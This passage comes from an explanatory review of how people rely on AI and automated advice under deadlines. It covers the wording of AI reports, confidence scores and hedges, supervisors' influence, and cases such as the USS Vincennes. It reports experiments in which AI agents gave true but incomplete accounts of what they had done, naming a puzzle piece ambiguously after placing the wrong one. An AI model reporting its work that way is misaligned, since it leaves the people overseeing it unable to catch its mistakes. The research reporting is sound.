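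If time pressure makes her estimates vary by 7 points instead of 5, her average reliance rises by 0.07 to 0.28, even though the AI doesn't influence her. That is slightly more than the increase Rosbach and colleagues found. Time pressure may well make estimates less consistent, since the experts' average error without the AI rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points under the countdown.

The paper also estimated how much weight the second estimate gave to the expert's first estimate and to the AI's prediction. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and that of the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis does account for the direction of change, but inconsistent estimates can distort it too. A hurried first estimate predicts the expert's next reading of the image less reliably, so it gets less weight. The AI's prediction can then get more weight because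 it and the expert's second estimate both depend on the number of tumour cells.

The AI probably influenced the experts, since small random changes are unlikely to produce an average reliance of about 0.5. Their estimates were also more accurate with the AI, although seeing the images a second time may have helped. The increase of 0.06 under time pressure is less certain, because some of it may be ordinary variation between repeated estimates. Researchers could measure that variation by having a group estimate the images twice without the AI, both with and without the countdown.

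### Why the findings conflict

Whether the advice comes before or after a person's own answer explains part of the disagreement. Accepting the advice is the quickest way to finish when it comes first, but someone who has already answered can finish fastest by keeping her answer. Time pressure may therefore push people towards whichever answer is already available. This would explain why overreliance rose in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment when the advice came first, and why Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI less when they had little time to reconsider.

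It doesn't obviously explain why advice after the inspection protected Rieger and Manzey's hurried luggage screeners, who must have used it to benefit. The difference may lie in which step was short, since their limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds applied to inspecting the image. As in the accumulation model, a brief look gives a person little evidence of her own, so later advice should influence her more if she has time to consider it. To test this, researchers would have to shorten the first look and the final decision separately, and give some people the advice before the look and others after it.

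Whether extra reliance helps depends mostly on how reliable the aid is and how hard the task is. Haduong and Smith's AI was right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so nobody could gain by following it more. Rice's group found gains with highly reliable aids, and Tunstall and Rice found them only for targets that people struggled to find alone. Rieger and Manzey also used a highly reliable aid but found no gain from time pressure, so reliability isn't enough if hurried people keep overruling the aid.

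Some of the conflict comes from what researchers measured. The main result reported from Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments is about performance, which can fall because people follow bad advice, reject good advice or search badly themselves. Two later papers cite the experiments for opposite conclusions. Salatino and colleagues treat them as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance, while Rosbach and colleagues list them as evidence that it can reduce reliance.

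Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can also give a misleading measure of reliance. Suppose the person in the first example follows her aid on 60% of pictures whether or not she is hurried. When the aid is wrong, her final answer matches it on those 60%, and on the other 40% whenever she makes the same mistake herself. As her own accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, her agreement with wrong advice rises from 72% to 76%, although she follows the aid no more than before. An experimenter can correct for this only by measuring how often people working without the aid make the same mistakes in the same time.

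Studies that test the same people with and without a deadline may also underestimate the effect of time pressure, because people could keep their hurried habits after the deadline is gone. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant rise in overreliance when participants switched between the two conditions, but a large one when each person worked under only one. The luggage experiments from 2022 and the studies of hotel reviews, drone attacks and tumour cells all tested the same people under both conditions, so they may have underestimated the effect too.

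## Does the wording of an AI report change how it is read?

Most of the experiments on time pressure used one fixed wording for the machine's advice. A language model can phrase the same finding in many ways, and a hurried operator may read only the first few words.

### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most participants (72%) chose A.

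Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die. Under B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose A, although saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

Wording may affect choices by changing which arguments people think of first. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, asked participants to list their arguments when choosing between a certain option and a risky one. Those who read the gain wording listed arguments for the certain option earlier and more often, which helped explain their choices.

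The two versions may not have the same content. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since the sentence leaves out the other 400, and it would then be reasonable to prefer it to "400 people will die." Two versions of a report about a machine may also differ in meaning, because readers may infer something from the writer's choice of words.

Most experiments on AI reports add something to the report, such as a confidence score, a hedge or an explanation, or leave something out, so they don't test framing in the strict sense.

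### Framing under a deadline

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, tested whether a deadline makes framing effects larger. In a typical trial, a participant received $78 and chose between a sure option and a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping all the money and a 74% chance of losing it. The sure option was worded as either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", both of which left the participant with $20. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the experiment with an eye tracker.

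The table shows how much more often people gambled after the "lose" wording than after the "keep" wording:

| Experiment | People | Time limits compared | Gap with more time | Gap with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 1 | 195 | None and 1 second | 19 points | 34 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 2 | 13 | None and 1.25 seconds | 13 points | 18 points |
| Guo and colleagues, 3 | 52 | 3 seconds and 1 second | 4 points | 14 points |
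| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | None and 1 second | 12 points | 30 points |

The gap grew in all four experiments. Careless guessing can't explain this, because it would move both rates towards 50% and shrink the gap.

Guo and colleagues suggest that framing effects come from fast, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning would correct. Eye-tracking data suggested a simpler explanation. With a one-second limit, people looked at only one option before choosing in 54% of trials, compared with 12% without a limit. They also looked at the sure option first more often when it was worded as a gain, and they rarely chose an option they hadn't looked at. With the "lose" wording, the deadline had no effect on choices and hardly changed where people looked first.

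Longer deadlines may have the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects in lottery choices and in the disease problem. Roberts and colleagues note that deadlines increased framing effects in studies that used pictures but reduced them in studies with more text. In *Intuitive Risk Aversion and Reflective Risk Taking in Gain-Framed Economic Games*, forcing people to decide quickly or slowly made no difference to their choices.

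There is also evidence that more thought doesn't always protect people from framing. In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) tested 86 people and found pronounced framing effects in those with high working memory capacity but not in those with low capacity. If people need time and effort to think of the arguments a wording suggests, a deadline could weaken the wording's influence.

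An operator with a minute to read a four-sentence summary is in a situation closer to Svenson and Benson's study than to the experiments in which students answered in about half a second. The one-second experiments are therefore weak evidence that a control-room deadline would make the operator more sensitive to wording. They may be more relevant to a glance at a coloured alert.

### Stated accuracy and confidence scores

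A true statement about a machine's accuracy can still mislead. An operator who has read that the waterworks detector is right about 98% of events would probably treat an alert differently from one who has read that most of its alerts are false.

Describing a machine as well tested can affect people even when time is short, as it did with the West Point cadets. But everyone in that study had a short time limit, so it can't show whether the description would have mattered more or less if they had had more time.

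People seem to be influenced more by their own experience of a machine than by what they read about it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

Confidence scores for individual cases can change how often people agree with an AI without making their decisions more accurate. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If an AI is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases, replacing its judgment with a person's in all of them helps only if the person would be right more than 60% of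 the time.

A much larger experiment measured only what people thought of an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Participants had to look at it for at least 30 seconds. Some saw a label of high or low confidence, some "85%" or "30%", and others sentences expressing confidence or doubt.

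Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. The form of the indicator made no significant difference. The 0.15-point gap is small, but it was about as large as the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

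In eight interviews from the same project, people disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An operator who read "probable fault, 87%" that way might not check the gauge.

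### Hedges

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" expresses doubt without a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but").

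| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 48% |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% | 40% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their overall accuracy, compared with no hedging. The changes with general hedges were smaller and not significant. Even with first-person hedges, people were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong, and they did no better overall than people without an AI.

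The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so participants couldn't use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The hedges probably helped by making people check the answers. Participants could use any source and spent about two minutes on each question. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, this group was also right more often than the group that saw no hedges (44% compared with 33%), perhaps because seeing hedges on some answers made people more careful with all of them.

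An operator who has no time to check can't benefit in this way. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and a hurried operator would be right 60% of the time on her own. If she follows 90% of the AI's unhedged answers, regardless of whether they are right, she will be right 82.5% of the time. If hedges added at random make her follow only 60% of the hedged answers, she will be right on 75% of those. When she can't check, hedges help her only if the AI attaches them mainly to its mistakes.

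Kim and colleagues found that hedging also affected trust ratings. Participants were less willing to use the AI with first-person hedges than the one without (2.91 compared with 3.25 out of 5), although they gave more correct answers with the hedges. Their beliefs about how trustworthy the AI was didn't change significantly. Raees and Papangelis warn more generally that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI when they should.

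The exact phrase can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's". Similar phrases sometimes had different results, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so chance may explain part of that difference.

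The part of an answer that carries the warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Participants who saw marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with the AI more, and were more confident in their own answers, than those who saw marks on the relations within an answer. The groups did not clearly differ in their confidence in the AI's answers.

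### Severity labels and the order of findings

A severity label such as "critical" describes how much harm a fault could do, not how likely the fault is. A hurried operator may confuse the two and assume that a fault labeled "critical" is probably real. If the software at a waterworks labels every possible chlorine failure "critical", the operator sees the same label whether the chance of a failure is 5% or 95%.

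In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants gave slightly higher trust ratings to a chatbot that labelled its confidence "high" or "low" than to one that gave percentages. This is a little indirect evidence about the effect of wording. It can't show whether the word "critical" makes operators more likely to shut down a line, because the labels described confidence rather than danger and nobody had to act on them.

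Colour may affect where people look before they read the label. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, sure gains and sure losses appeared in different shades of grey, and people seem to have noticed the shade from the corner of their eye and used it to decide where to look first. A red banner could draw a hurried operator's attention in the same way. If she acts after one look, she may never see the gauge reading beside it.

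The order of findings could matter for the same reason. Suppose a summary opens with "Probable fault in pump 2" and mentions a normal flow gauge reading in its fourth sentence. A reader who stops after the first sentence won't see that reading.

When people chose between two gambles, the one they saw first had no advantage once they had looked at both. With a one-second limit, people who looked at both tended to choose the one they saw second. They seem to have accepted the first gamble if it was good enough and looked at the other only if it wasn't. This suggests that order matters mainly when people stop early. But choosing between two gambles is much simpler than reading a report, where each sentence may change the meaning of the one before it.

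### Explanations

An explanation might help people notice an AI's mistake by letting them check its reasoning, or it might just make the answer more convincing. Poelitz and colleagues cite two experiments that fit the second possibility. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people accept more recommendations without improving results beyond what confidence scores alone achieved. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject incorrect advice.

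Neither result shows what happens when people have little time to read the explanation. Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment combined explanations with a time limit, but its evidence was too weak to show what difference the explanations made.

### Facts that a report leaves out

A report with no false statements can still mislead people if it omits the detail they need to spot a mistake. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A human helper, who could see the target pattern, told an AI which pieces to place. The helper could not see the AI's board or the 24 similar-looking pieces that the AI could see.

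If the helper asked for "the pink spiral piece" and there were two, the AI might choose the wrong one and report that it had placed the pink spiral piece. The message was true, but the helper couldn't tell from it which piece the AI had used. The AI models asked which piece the helper meant in only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, depending on the model.

The researchers showed such exchanges to 210 people and asked how they would respond in the helper's place. When participants saw the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements. They also rated how likely each placement was to be right, but these ratings distinguished right placements from wrong ones no better than chance.

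Other participants saw messages that described the piece precisely and were about five words longer on average. Messages about wrong placements also included a hedge. These participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones. Counting each rejection as a "problem" response gives a d′ of about 1, so they were better at telling right placements from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

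This result shows what ideal hedges could achieve, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged only those. When they hedged according to the AI's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes, participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

The experiment tested wording rather than time pressure, and the participants' choices had no consequences. It also can't show how often a doctor or a security analyst would miss a fact left out of a longer summary. But they could have the same problem, because someone who sees only the summary can't directly see what is missing. The problem is more serious when an AI agent reports on its own work.

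### "No confirmed fault" and "fault not excluded"

Suppose that on another night the waterworks detector estimates a 40% chance of a fault in pump 2. The software treats a fault as confirmed at 95% or more and as excluded at 5% or less. A language model could accurately write either "Pump 2: no confirmed fault" or "Pump 2: fault not excluded".

| | "No confirmed fault" | "Fault not excluded" |
|---|---|---|
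| True if the chance of a fault is | Below 95% | Above 5% |
| What a hurried operator might do | Keep the line running and turn to other work | Shut the line |
| The mistake she risks | Missing a fault | Shutting down a healthy line |

These reactions are predictions, not measurements. A supervisor who spoke either sentence aloud might have a similar effect.

The two sentences differ slightly in content, so this is not strict framing, but the difference is too small to justify opposite actions. If the operator had considered every probability of a fault from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand, her average estimate would be 47.5% after reading "no confirmed fault" and 52.5% after reading "fault not excluded".

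The operator might still have a good reason to react differently to the two wordings. An engineer who writes "no confirmed fault" probably believes that the pump is fine, and one who writes "fault not excluded" is probably worried. But reading a language model's report the same way would be a mistake if the model's choice of words had nothing to do with the probability of a fault. The wording would then change how readily the operator concludes that there is a fault (her criterion) without making her better at telling faults from normal operation (her sensitivity).

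The right action depends on the probability of a fault and on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a missed fault is four times as harmful as a needless shutdown, and she has no time to check. She should then shut the line if the chance of a fault is above 20%, so she should shut it at 40% and keep it running at 10%. Both sentences are true at both probabilities, so neither gives her enough information to decide.

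Besides the 40%, both sentences leave out which reading the detector flagged, how far it was from normal and whether the independent flow gauge agrees. "No confirmed fault" could describe a pump that has just passed a test or one that nobody has tested. Both sentences also omit the time left before under-treated water could reach the mains, which may matter most because with ten minutes she could check the pump instead of acting on either sentence.

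## Does a supervisor's account of events change what the operator sees?

Operators often read an alert while someone senior is telling them what it means. Suppose the waterworks operator is looking at the red line when her shift manager says, "It's that pump again." If he knows a mechanic found a worn seal in pump 2 that afternoon, he is giving her information. His remark may also make her expect a failed pump and read an unclear gauge as low. Or she may think the pump is fine but shut the line anyway because she doesn't want to contradict him.

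In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence (accepting what someone says as evidence about the world) from normative influence (going along with what other people expect). Information can change what a person expects, and that expectation can then distort how they read later evidence.

An experimenter who records only whether the operator shut the line can't tell whether the manager's remark changed what she was willing to say, her criterion for reporting a fault, or what she saw. If it changed only what she was willing to say, she would answer differently in private. If it lowered her criterion, she would have more hits and more false alarms, with about the same sensitivity. If it changed what she saw, she would report a different gauge reading. This last change is the hardest to prove, because someone who has accepted a diagnosis may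 describe the gauge in a way that fits it.

### When deferring is reasonable

In another invented case, an operator at an air base is watching an unidentified drone. From experience, she puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Her display then shows a flight path that is five times as likely for a harmless drone as for an attacking one. The odds fall to 1 to 20, or 4.8%.

Her supervisor says, "I think it's an attack." Suppose he has just spoken to a second radar station, and he gives such warnings six times as often when there is an attack as when there isn't. His warning raises the odds of an attack from 1:20 to 6:20, or from about 5% to 23%. If a missed attack would do ten times as much harm as a needless alarm, she should sound the alarm whenever the probability is above about 9%. She was therefore right to wait before he spoke, and she is right to sound the alarm now,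 even though her display still points to "harmless". Someone who saw only that she overruled her instruments on a superior's word might call it blind obedience.

But the supervisor may have spoken to nobody else and may just be repeating what the operator told him ten minutes ago, that the drone looked suspicious. Her odds of 1 to 4 already account for that suspicion, so the probability should stay at 4.8%, even though his words and rank are the same in both cases.

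Often she won't know whether he has his own source or is only repeating her report. Suppose the two are equally likely. If he is repeating her report, he gives the warning whether or not there is an attack. If he has his own source, he gives it in 60% of attacks and 10% of harmless flights. Overall, she would hear the warning in 80% of attacks and 55% of harmless flights. Because the warning is only about 1.5 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless flight, it raises the probability of an attack to just 6.8%, which is too low for an alarm. She can ask "How do you know?" in two seconds, and his answer may show whether he has his own source.

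Expectation can also lead the operator to count a warning twice. Suppose she would normally judge a flight path five times as likely for a harmless drone as for a hostile one, but the warning makes her judge the same path only twice as likely. If she also treats the warning as evidence, it affects her conclusion both directly and through how she reads the display.

| Probability of an attack | She reads the display correctly | The warning changes how she reads it |
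|---|---|---|
| The supervisor has his own source | 23% | 43% |
| The supervisor is repeating her report | 4.8% | 11% |

At 11%, the operator would sound the alarm with no evidence except her own earlier suspicion. If she then told the supervisor she agreed with him, he might take that as confirmation.

### Pressure to agree

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. In his 1956 report, 123 participants went along with them on about 37% of those rounds. Few said afterwards that they had seen the lines the way the group did. More often they had doubted their own judgment, or had known the right answer but not wanted to stand out. People who wrote their answers privately went along much less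 often, which means much of the effect was on what people said aloud.

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) used a similar design to study advice from an AI. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers classified images, a task they could do perfectly without help. Substantial percentages of them still followed wrong AI recommendations. Their discomfort about disagreeing with the AI partly explained this, which the paper treats as a sign of normative pressure.

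This is a good test because the images were easy, so the workers had little to learn from the AI. The evidence about discomfort is weaker, because suspecting that they have misunderstood the task could cause people both to feel uneasy and to give in. Crowd-workers may also have a practical reason to agree with the AI if they suspect that whoever pays them will check their answers against it. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants that nobody would compare their answers with the AI's.

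People conformed less when they believed their decisions had a high impact on real life, which is encouraging for control rooms. But a manager in the room adds a pressure that the AI alone doesn't. High stakes give an operator more reason to get the answer right, but may also make it harder to defy the manager who will write her appraisal.

### What people hear beforehand

A supervisor can also influence an operator long before an alert, by telling her what kind of system she is working with. In an experiment published in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to an AI companion for mental health. They told some participants that the AI had caring motives, some that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had none. People who expected a caring AI rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, although only the description differed between the groups.

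The participants may have perceived the AI accurately, because people who expect a friendly chatbot may write to it in a friendlier way and get friendlier replies, which makes the description partly true. This can't happen with an alert on a screen, which doesn't respond to the operator's tone. The experiment also had no right answers, so it measured people's opinions of an AI rather than their ability to notice its mistakes. The West Point cadets provide better evidence on this, since they changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser was well tested.

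In 1999 Rose Hatala, Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks tested how suggestions about individual cases affect medical diagnosis. They gave cardiologists, residents and medical students electrocardiograms to read, with a short patient history that suggested the correct diagnosis, one that suggested a wrong diagnosis, or no history. Compared with no history, a misleading history lowered accuracy by about five percentage points among cardiologists and by roughly 20 among residents and students, while a helpful one raised it.

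The histories also affected which features of the trace people listed. Similarly, Vicki LeBlanc, with Norman and Brooks, found that when trainees looked at photographs of patients with textbook signs of a disease, those given a wrong diagnosis reported more signs that fitted it. A change in the features people report is stronger evidence than a change in diagnosis that a suggestion alters what they see. But a trainee who has accepted a diagnosis may list signs she knows go with it without having seen them.

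Doctors should consider a patient's history, since chest pain, for example, makes a heart attack more likely. When experimenters deliberately supply misleading histories, those histories are much less reliable than the ones doctors get in a clinic. The results show that a suggestive history can mislead doctors, especially beginners, but they don't show that doctors would do better without one.

### Fingerprints and confessions

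Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners in 2006. Each examiner received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told them that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a man's print to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners were supposed to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was not enough information to decide, and one still called them a match.

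The experiment had no group that re-examined old prints without the story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Dror and Charlton included that comparison in a second study, where six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. The examiners changed their conclusions on four of the 24 pairs that came with a misleading story, such as that the suspect had confessed, and on two of the 24 that came without one. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the two changes made without a misleading story show how hard some of these judgments are.

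Suppose a detective truthfully tells a fingerprint examiner that the suspect has confessed. The confession makes a match more likely, so an examiner who wants to be right as often as possible should take it into account. But the jury will hear about the confession separately and assume that the fingerprint is additional evidence, so it will count the confession twice.

An operator's report can mislead in the same way. Suppose a waterworks manager says that the pump has failed, and this moves the operator from "unclear" to "probable fault". That may be her best estimate, but the manager will take it as support for what he already thought. To be useful to him, she has to tell him how she read the gauge before she took his opinion into account.

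### When a person and a machine disagree

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over southern Germany. Each had a system that gave its crew instructions for avoiding the other plane. The passenger jet's crew received an instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told them to descend. The co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The cargo plane also descended, as its own system instructed, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board both.

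*In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, uses the collision to introduce an experiment on such conflicts. In the experiment, 126 students were asked to choose the safest route for a military convoy. A map of past bomb locations favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who felt the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, and those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less.

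These are correlations between questionnaire answers. The researchers did not vary the risk or the workload, and the results cover the students' trust ratings but not the routes they chose. Pearson and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, with 40 participants, found the opposite pattern in behaviour, with people relying more on the automation when the risk was higher. Both results could be true if people say they trust a person and then follow the map, but neither experiment reported both trust and choices.

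There is evidence that a label can affect what people say about advice more clearly than what they do with it. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, though human experts had prepared all of it. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI. Yet wrong advice lowered the physicians' diagnostic accuracy whichever label it had.

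Operators may not trust a machine more after it catches a supervisor's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed a problem and an AI assistant caught it. People had less trust in an adviser who missed a problem, but they didn't trust the AI more for correcting it. They may have treated the adviser as the person in charge and the AI as the adviser's tool.

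### Rank in the cockpit

Pilots have long studied how rank affects whether people speak up. On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida jet began its take-off from Washington in snow. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the instruments showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer, who was flying, said several times that something wasn't right. The captain answered that it was right. The first officer disagreed once more, then said maybe it was. The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people.

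The first officer had noticed the anomaly, so the captain's rank didn't keep him from seeing it. It is less clear why he gave way. He may have taken the captain's answer as evidence because the captain had more experience, or he may have deferred to him as his superior. "Maybe it is" could mean that he had changed his mind or only that he had stopped arguing.

In a 1971 simulator study, Harper, Kidera and Cullen had captains pretend to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach in poor visibility. In about a quarter of these flights, the plane hit the ground because the first officer did not take control. Some first officers may have hesitated to take over from a captain, while others may not have noticed in time that anything was wrong. To show how much of the delay was due to rank, the study would have needed a version in which the first officer became incapacitated instead.

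Accident records suggest that mistakes by senior pilots are harder to correct. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents and found that in 31 of them someone had failed to notice or challenge another crew member's error. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns flying. But captains may choose to fly the more difficult flights, which would explain part of the imbalance.

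### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat from the air. Most of what the public knows about those minutes comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

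The mistake began with the operator responsible for identifying aircraft, not with a supervisor. About three minutes after the airliner took off, he picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner when it was over the airfield, but the receiver did not follow it as it flew away, and investigators concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14 over the ship's internal radio, and a colleague typed "F-14" next to the airliner's symbol on the large screen in front of the captain.

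The officer who advised the captain on air threats then accepted the label, and the crew told the admiral in command of US forces in the Gulf that an F-14 was approaching. The admiral had no live data to check this against. He agreed that the ship could fire, but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. By then the crew was addressing its radio warnings to an "Iranian fighter". An operator who heard them could easily have believed that his superiors had confirmed the identification, when they had only accepted it from the operators.

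One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the crew also checked the airline schedule but found no matching flight, partly because Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

### The reports of a descent

When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, the tactical information coordinator, one of the ship's operators, began to report that it was losing altitude, as an attacking aircraft might. The ship's recordings show that it climbed the whole time. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the screen in front of him, which would have shown the climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had made the reports. The captain decided to fire within about half a minute of the first report.

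The investigators suggested that stress and expectation had led the coordinator to unconsciously distort the data to fit an attack, a distortion they called "scenario fulfillment". They also considered that he may simply have confused altitude with range on his screen, or called out only the shrinking range, which others then mistook for a falling altitude.

*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) describes a very different explanation. The ship first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the computer then changed its number to 4131, and 4474 went to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. Anyone who still asked for 4474 would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) compares the crew's recollections with the recorded data and supports this explanation, as Cox does. If it is right, the crew perceived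 the data correctly, and their expectation of an attack only stopped them from asking why the numbers had changed.

The official investigation ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. However, the US Department of Defense's own timeline shows that an operator briefly called up 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit. By then, that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but two members of the crew later remembered 445 and 450. But several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell after the missiles had hit, so some of the crew may have reconstructed their memories of the descent afterwards.

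The ship's captain, Will Rogers, argued against scenario fulfilment. Roberts quotes his account of a report in which a medical team called it highly implausible that five or more people would misread their screens in the same way. But some of them may have relied on another person's report rather than their own screens. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three others had supported the coordinator's belief and that it was not clear they had reached it independently. Suppose that each report of a descent is three times as likely if the aircraft is descending as if it isn't. Four independent reports would favour a descent by 81 to 1, but if three of the men were relying on the fourth, the four reports together would favour it by only 3 to 1.

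### The ship that kept quiet

Independent radar on a smaller US warship nearby, the Sides, also showed the airliner climbing, and two crew members thought it was a pilgrim flight. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides told the investigators that he had decided the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Cox writes that the captain thought it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes crew, because he assumed that their more advanced radar, part of the Aegis combat system, gave them a better picture.

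On that account, the captain of the Sides stayed silent because he thought the other ship's crew knew more, not because he was afraid to disagree. Such deference can be reasonable for one person and still harm the group. If everyone who reads the situation differently assumes that the others know better, nobody hears the evidence against the shared view.

It is uncertain how much the label mattered. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the crew would still have treated the aircraft as unidentified and assumed hostile without it. Crowe agreed, and doubted that the reports of a descent had been decisive. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal.

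Accounts also differ on what Aegis "identified". The recordings contain only the aircraft's climb, speed and course, and a transponder code that airliners and military aircraft can both send. This doesn't fit Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected a correct identification. Crowe said that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew overlooked data that pointed towards an airliner, but Aegis had given them no identification to reject, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that leaked findings blamed the crew's misreading of the radar data, not the system.

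The wrong account was still being repeated after the emergency ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. He was repeating what the ship had reported, so anyone comparing his statement with the ship's report would have found that they agreed, even though both were wrong.

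### A supervisor, an alert and a deadline

None of these experiments combined a supervisor's account, an AI alert and a deadline, so the answer for a control room has to be inferred from separate findings. Good evidence shows that other people's accounts change what someone decides and says, but the evidence that they change what she sees is weaker. A deadline would probably strengthen the effect when the supervisor speaks first, because an operator with little time to gather her own evidence relies more on her initial belief. She also has less time to ask the supervisor how he knows.

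An AI system can make a supervisor's opinion look more independent than it is. If a waterworks manager has read only a language model's summary of an alert, his "It's that pump again" adds no evidence to the alert, however sure he sounds. An operator who counts the alert, the summary and the manager as three sources may be relying on a single faulty sensor.

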